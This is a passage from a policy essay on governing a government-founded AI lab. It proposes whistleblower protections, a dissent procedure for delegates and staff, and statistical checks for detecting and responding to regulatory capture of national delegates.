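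A joint lab's legal form determines whether these laws would apply to it. A European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, the form planned for EFAI, is subject to EU law and the law of the country where it has its seat, so its employees should be able to use that country's whistleblower law. Researchers on loan from a university or company may have a different employer, and the consortium's statutes should make clear who protects them. California's law would matter mainly if the lab had employees there.

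A lab founded by treaty could be immune from national courts, as CERN is. CERN's staff instead take employment disputes to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted such immunity where employees had a reasonable alternative way to protect their rights. But such a tribunal mainly applies the organisation's own rules, so it may have little to enforce if those rules do not protect an engineer who contacts a delegate. The founders of a treaty-based lab should therefore write this protection into its staff rules or waive its immunity for claims of retaliation.

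### A model procedure

The table sets out a procedure for both groups. The deadlines are suggestions, chosen to be short enough for a release decision.

| | Delegate who disagrees with other delegates | Lab employee who disagrees with management |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Any delegate or resident representative | Any employee, contractor or researcher on loan |
| Where it goes | The delegate's minister, with a copy to the other members' ministers | An officer who works for the delegates, and then every delegate |
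| Acknowledgement | Two working days | Two working days |
| Review | The minister's office, with advice from outside the sponsoring ministry | Three people from outside the team concerned, one from the dissenter's list |
| Reasoned answer | Ten working days, signed by the minister | Fifteen working days, signed by the delegates |
| Confidentiality | Named, but secret outside the member governments | Named, or through an intermediary who knows the person's identity |
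| Protection | The dissent stays on file if the government recalls the delegate | The lab must prove that any later penalty had another cause |

The two columns differ because ministers and delegates have different jobs. A delegate's objection may be about how much risk the public should bear, which a minister can decide without a technical panel. An engineer's objection is more likely to be about a test, so someone needs to examine the test before the delegates answer. The NRC's trials suggest that a review can sometimes take less than 15 working days.

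Dissent should also accompany the proposal it concerns. When State Department offices disagree, the official who makes the final decision must receive the dissenting office's memo. A lab's managers could likewise be required to attach every open objection to a request for release, so that delegates would see objections they might not have known to ask about.

An objection should delay a decision only if the decision would be hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. If objections could delay any decision, a delegate could use them to hold up a rival country's project, and an engineer could use them to reopen every lost argument. Even for a release, each objection should cause only one delay of fixed length unless new evidence appears. If that period ends without an answer to the objection, the release should continue to wait, because managers could otherwise defeat an objection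 by ignoring it.

Some objections will be wrong, and a dissenter may also be captured, perhaps by a rival lab or campaign group. The reviewers should therefore judge the evidence without asking who benefits from it, as the NRC told its panels to do. Delegates who reject an objection should say what evidence would have persuaded them.

The members should also watch for signs that the procedure is failing. The most obvious sign is an absence of filings, but at a small lab this can happen by chance. The NRC's two processes together received about 18 objections a year from roughly 3,500 staff. At that rate, a lab with 300 employees would expect about 1.5 a year. If filings arrive independently, about one year in five would have none, but three years in a row without a filing would happen only about 1% of the time. An anonymous survey can give an earlier warning. If a quarter of the engineers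 say they disagreed with a safety decision and none of them filed, the delegates should find out why.

Identical replies suggest that nobody is considering the objections. Former diplomats told POGO that answers from the Dissent Channel may just restate existing policy. An outside reviewer could read a year's replies with the names removed and check whether each one addresses the dissenter's main argument. If the reviewer can't match the replies to the objections, ministers or delegates are probably signing a standard letter.

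Leaks to the press may also mean that people have lost faith in the procedure, although some will leak because they want publicity. A more worrying sign is dissenters leaving early, getting worse appraisals than before or no longer being invited to meetings. A lab will have too few dissenters for reliable statistics, so someone outside its management should interview each dissenter, including those who have left, a year after they file.

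## Checking delegates for capture and acting on the result

A delegate who never files a dissent may be captured, or may have studied the lab closely and found little to object to. A check that counts agreement with staff as a sign of capture would penalise delegates for learning about the lab, which is what governments send them to do.

Research on regulators has the same problem. The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee studied rulemaking at the US Department of Transportation from 2002 to 2005. She inferred capture where an industry took part heavily and repeatedly got what it wanted, apparently against the wishes of other political actors. Wallach objects in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* that the data would look the same if businesses had simply won their arguments.

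### What it takes to show capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- Define the public interest in a way that others could challenge and show to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

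Hardly any case meets Carpenter and Moss's standards for diagnosing capture. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline market, comes closest, but even there they find the industry's part in the shift hard to prove. They accept that their standards may miss some real capture, but think false diagnoses are far more common.

In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting. In a famous diagnosis of capture, later scholars assumed that established stations had wanted to keep out competitors. Researchers have since gone back to the records, and Moss and Carpenter report that there is essentially no evidence of this. Listeners and manufacturers also supported the decision, and according to Wallach the broadcasters themselves were divided. The scholars had noticed who benefited but hadn't checked who else supported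 the decision.

Delegates can also agree with the lab without having been captured. Carpenter and Moss (2013) point out in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that the public's interest and an industry's may coincide on some questions. This will happen often at a non-profit lab that governments founded.

A home government could meet the first standard by writing down, before the posting starts, how much risk it accepts and what it wants from the lab. It could then check whether the delegate's judgment has shifted. The requirement to show intent is a poor fit here, because staff can pass on their outlook without meaning to. But Carpenter and Moss apply it to cultural capture too, so by their definition a delegate who picked up the staff's views over two years of casual contact, without anyone intending it, would not count as captured.

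Kwak's account of cultural capture does allow for such influence, but he admits that it is hard to prove. He wrote in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), "I completely concede the identification problem." He explained that regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes, and that nobody collects data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

Kwak still thought some cases were clear, and cited emails from inside the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). James Kidney, an SEC lawyer, had wanted to pursue senior executives at Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment. He warned colleagues of the risk "that we adopt the thinking of those sponsoring these structures". Kwak thought the head of the investigating team, judging by one email, sympathized with the people under investigation and seemed to see them as good people who had made one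 mistake. But Kwak also accepted that the SEC might have lost the wider case, so even the private emails don't rule out a respectable legal reason for its decision.

A home government has an easier task than a scholar trying to prove capture. It only has to decide how far to rely on a delegate's judgment, and it can act on weak evidence if the action is mild.

### Five checks, in order

The government should record the delegate's opinions on the first day, before the delegate meets the staff. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the hard part of his research was telling cultural capture from plain ideology. This record makes that much easier. It should include numerical estimates, such as the chance that one of the lab's models will contribute to a serious incident in the next 12 months, with "serious" defined by a number of deaths or a sum of damage.

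The record should also cover each delegate's values, such as how long a delay they would accept to reduce the risk by one percentage point. If that answer moves towards the lab staff's, learning about the technology explains the change less well than it would explain a new estimate of the risk.

The delegate should then answer the same questions, with the same wording, every year and give reasons for any change in their answers. The government could add the Dutch survey's questions about identification. The delegate should also write down the best case against their own estimate. In an experiment that Kwak cites, people playing the two sides of a lawsuit lost their self-serving bias when they had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

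A yearly record shows that a delegate's judgments have changed, but not why. The lab may have become safer, or everyone in the field may have learned something. The third check therefore uses a comparison panel of people outside the lab, who judge the same questions as the delegates from the same documents. Its members might include computer security specialists, accident investigators and AI researchers with no ties to the lab or its suppliers. They should answer on the same dates as the delegates, beginning before the postings start.

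Panel members should write down their estimates separately before discussing them. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) notes that the people with the most relevant expertise do not necessarily have the most influence in a group, and that experts with narrower experience tend to hold stronger opinions. If the members talked first, the panel might report the view of its most confident member.

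The fourth check is to score forecasts against events. Serious incidents are too rare to be much use for this. If the true risk of one is 12% a year, the lab will still have a year without one 88% of the time, and each quiet year will make a delegate who said 5% look more accurate than a panel that said 12%. Five quiet years in a row are only about 1.5 times as likely if the risk is 5% as if it is 12%. One disaster would also prove little, because a reasonable policy can have an unlucky result, as Kwak points out about the financial crisis.

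Delegates should therefore also forecast smaller events that happen often, such as whether an outside team will get past the new model's safeguards within 30 days, or whether staff will fail to finish the evaluation they promised for June. If a delegate gives each of 20 such setbacks a 20% chance, about four should happen. Eight or more would happen only about 3% of the time if the estimates were right and the setbacks were independent. The direction of the errors matters most, because a delegate who is merely bad at forecasting should sometimes be too pessimistic about the lab.

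Finally, reviewers should read the delegate's votes and questions. A count of votes with the staff is weak evidence by itself, since most proposals may be sensible. Votes can also change for political reasons. Moss and Carpenter describe research on the American mine safety regulator, which found that changes of political leadership affected enforcement beyond the industry's influence. A delegate who becomes more lenient after an election at home may be following new instructions.

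A delegate's questions are more revealing. Reviewers can look for requests that staff had not anticipated, such as one for a test missing from the summary, and check whether the delegate followed up when the answer was incomplete. They can also trace the evidence in a delegate's reports to its source. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) similarly examined who had supplied which evidence in 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI, instead of inferring influence from the final rules. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, which would be surprising if they were swamping regulators with technical material.

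If nearly all of a delegate's evidence comes from staff, the delegate depends on them but isn't necessarily captured. Citing a source also doesn't mean accepting it. Tran and colleagues mention an earlier study of 854 federal rules in which agencies often cited comments they later rejected.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already reviews its inspectors in a related way. Its March 2025 manual chapter, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, requires managers to watch each permanently assigned inspector at work at least once a year if practicable. They consider whether the inspector independently verifies what plant staff say, gives the NRC's regional managers a balanced account, and interprets facts without bias. They also tour the plant themselves, partly to judge how accurately the inspector has described it. Each inspector's annual review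 must assess objectivity, which the NRC defines as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards the plant.

That definition would suit delegates, since a delegate who opposes everything the staff propose has also stopped weighing evidence. The manager's tour works like a one-person comparison panel. But the chapter gives no figures on how often these reviews find a problem, and an inspector may behave better than usual during a manager's yearly visit.

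### An invented case

Suppose a lab has 12 delegates. Before they start, the delegates and the comparison panel both have a median estimate of 20% for the chance of a serious incident in the next year. Two years later the delegates' median has fallen to 5%. The panel, which has read the same public documents, has come down only to 12%.

The delegates have also seen confidential test results, so it isn't yet fair to judge them by the seven-point gap. The government gives the panel members security clearance and shows them the same results, after they have committed to their first answer. Their median estimate then falls to 9%. The delegates' estimate fell by 15 points. Public evidence moved the panel by eight points and confidential evidence by another three, which leaves four points of the delegates' change unexplained.

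The four-point difference could still come from the delegates' expertise. They have questioned engineers, watched tests and seen how staff react when something breaks, and little of this gets into a file. A single further observation, twice as likely at a safe lab as at a dangerous one, would be enough to close the gap, taking the panel from 9% (odds of about 1 to 10) to about 5% (odds of about 1 to 19).

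The government should therefore ask the delegates what they know that the panel does not. They might answer that staff twice stopped a training run on their own initiative when a monitoring system failed. The panel can check this and revise its estimate. If the delegates can say only that they know and trust the staff, the gap between their estimate and the panel's stays unexplained. They may be judging the staff's character well, but they would give the same answer if friendship had biased them.

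The panel may also be the side that is wrong. Its members could be too cautious because they would be embarrassed to have missed a disaster, or they may not have had time to understand the tests. The 11 explained points are not certain to be sound either, because staff ran the tests and wrote many of the documents. Misleading documents would mislead the panel as well as the delegates, so the comparison can detect only the added effect of contact with staff.

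A dozen people are also too few to prove much. Suppose each delegate's answer was equally likely to fall above or below the panel's 9%. Ten or more of the 12 would fall below it by luck about 2% of the time, and nine or more about 7%. Ten low answers would be hard to dismiss as chance if the delegates had formed their views separately, but they attend the same briefings and talk to one another. If their answers reflect only three independent opinions, all three would be low by luck one time in eight. Even if the difference were too large to be luck, the group's median would not show what caused it or which delegates are captured.

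### How often a flag would be wrong

To act on the checks, a government needs a rule for when a result is worrying enough to flag a delegate. Any rule will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 20% of delegates are captured, and a check catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. The table shows what would happen with 100 delegates.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured | 14 | 6 | 20 |
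| Not captured | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| **Total** | **30** | **70** | **100** |

Only 14 of the 30 flagged delegates (47%) are captured. A minister who recalled every flagged delegate would remove more independent delegates than captured ones and leave six captured delegates in place. If only 10% of delegates were captured, the share of correct flags would fall to 28%.

Requiring flags from two checks helps if the checks are independent. With two checks of this accuracy, about 75% of the delegates flagged by both would actually be captured, but this rule would catch only about half of all captured delegates. The gain would be smaller if both checks relied on the same panel, because one mistake by the panel could cause both flags.

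All these rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Carpenter wrote in a ProMarket essay that society has not agreed on measurements or warning signs for regulatory capture. He suggested that an agreed capture "index" might at least prompt officials to think harder about industry influence. A lab's members could build a rough index by recording each flag and the result of its later review, though with so few delegates it would take many years to become reliable.

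### Graded responses

About half the flags may be wrong, so a government's first response should not harm a delegate who is in fact independent. The government can go further as evidence accumulates.

| Response | When to use it | Cost if the delegate is independent |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | One check raises a flag | A few days' work |
| More outside contact | The delegate's explanation leaves a gap | A few weeks away from the lab |
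| Paired vote | Two separate checks agree | Slower decisions and some embarrassment |
| Early rotation | The pattern lasts a year despite the other steps | Loss of the delegate's knowledge of the lab |

The government should ask someone who doesn't work with the lab's staff to review the evidence behind the delegate's latest important recommendation, without telling them what the delegate recommended. If the reviewer reaches the same conclusion, the government has some evidence that the recommendation was sound and that the delegate hasn't been captured. If they disagree, it can ask both to explain the difference before anyone mentions capture.

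More outside contact means replacing some staff briefings with briefings from other people, or sending the delegate to work with evaluators elsewhere for a few weeks. This is most useful if the delegate has drifted without noticing, because fresh comparisons may lead them to correct their own estimate.

Under a paired vote, the delegate keeps the seat but needs a second official's agreement on decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a release. The second official works in the home country and reads the evidence separately. If the two disagree, the delegate asks the other members for more time and the minister decides. This limits the harm a captured delegate could do without requiring the government to settle whether the delegate is captured. The government could also require paired votes of every delegate on such decisions, which would remove the stigma.

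Early rotation should be the last step, because the government loses a delegate who may have taken a year to become competent. The NRC's manual calls for immediate corrective measures when patterns suggest that an inspector has lost objectivity. A home government should likewise look for a pattern across several decisions rather than one surprising vote. If it does rotate a delegate out early, it should treat this as an ordinary reassignment and guarantee the delegate a suitable job at home, because delegates who expect disgrace have reason to hide a change of mind.

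An urgent decision may not leave time to go through the steps in order. If a flag appears a week before a vote on release, the government should go straight to a paired vote, since a short delay does less damage than an irreversible mistake. For the delegate's other work, it can still start with a second opinion.

### How delegates and governments could abuse the checks

Delegates who know how the checks work can learn to pass them, most easily by copying the panel's answers. A delegate who privately thinks the risk is 5% can report 10% to match the panel, appear independent, and keep voting as if the risk were 5%. The government should therefore keep the panel's answers secret until the delegates have submitted theirs, and compare each delegate's estimates with their votes. If a delegate reports a high risk but never asks for a safeguard, the government should ask them to explain why.

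Scoring forecasts gives only weak protection against this. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and honest reporting gives the best average over many forecasts. But a delegate who thinks an event has a 5% chance and reports 10% worsens their expected score by only 0.0025, which nobody would notice among a dozen forecasts.

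Questions are even easier to fake. If reviewers count them, delegates will ask more, and staff may suggest some that are easy to answer. Reviewers should instead read a random sample of exchanges and judge whether the answers could have changed the delegate's vote. Staff could also game the comparison by choosing favorable confidential files for the panel, so the panel should be able to pick documents from the lab's full index.

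A more serious misuse would be for a government to call a delegate captured because it dislikes the delegate's conclusions. Wallach warns that talk of capture lets people present accusations of bad faith as neutral science and avoid showing why a policy is wrong. Baxter compares such talk to a losing boxer's claim that he was robbed, which he may make even when the judges got it right. A minister who wants to leave the project could use a low risk estimate to discredit a delegate who supports it. A minister who has promised voters a successful lab could call a sceptical delegate antagonistic.

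The government should set the rules for flagging delegates before the posting begins, and apply them equally to delegates whose views move towards the staff's and those whose views move away. Delegates should see the results, answer them in writing and be able to appeal to someone outside the ministry that sponsors the lab. The results should not affect pay or promotion. If delegates file fewer dissents after the first flags, they may have concluded that disagreement is dangerous.

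Choosing a reviewer is also difficult. In his essay, Carpenter considers inspectors general, who investigate American agencies from within and have the powers to trace an industry's influence, but he worries that they are too busy. He is also wary of universities because of who funds them. The members of a joint lab could share a small review office whose reviewers assess only delegates from other countries. Those reviewers might have national rivalries, but they would have less reason to protect the delegate's minister.

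Before any early rotation, the reviewers should compare the case with others in the file. If a minister wants to remove a delegate who has just opposed a release, the reviewers should ask whether the same minister acted when a delegate who supported the lab had an equally worrying result.
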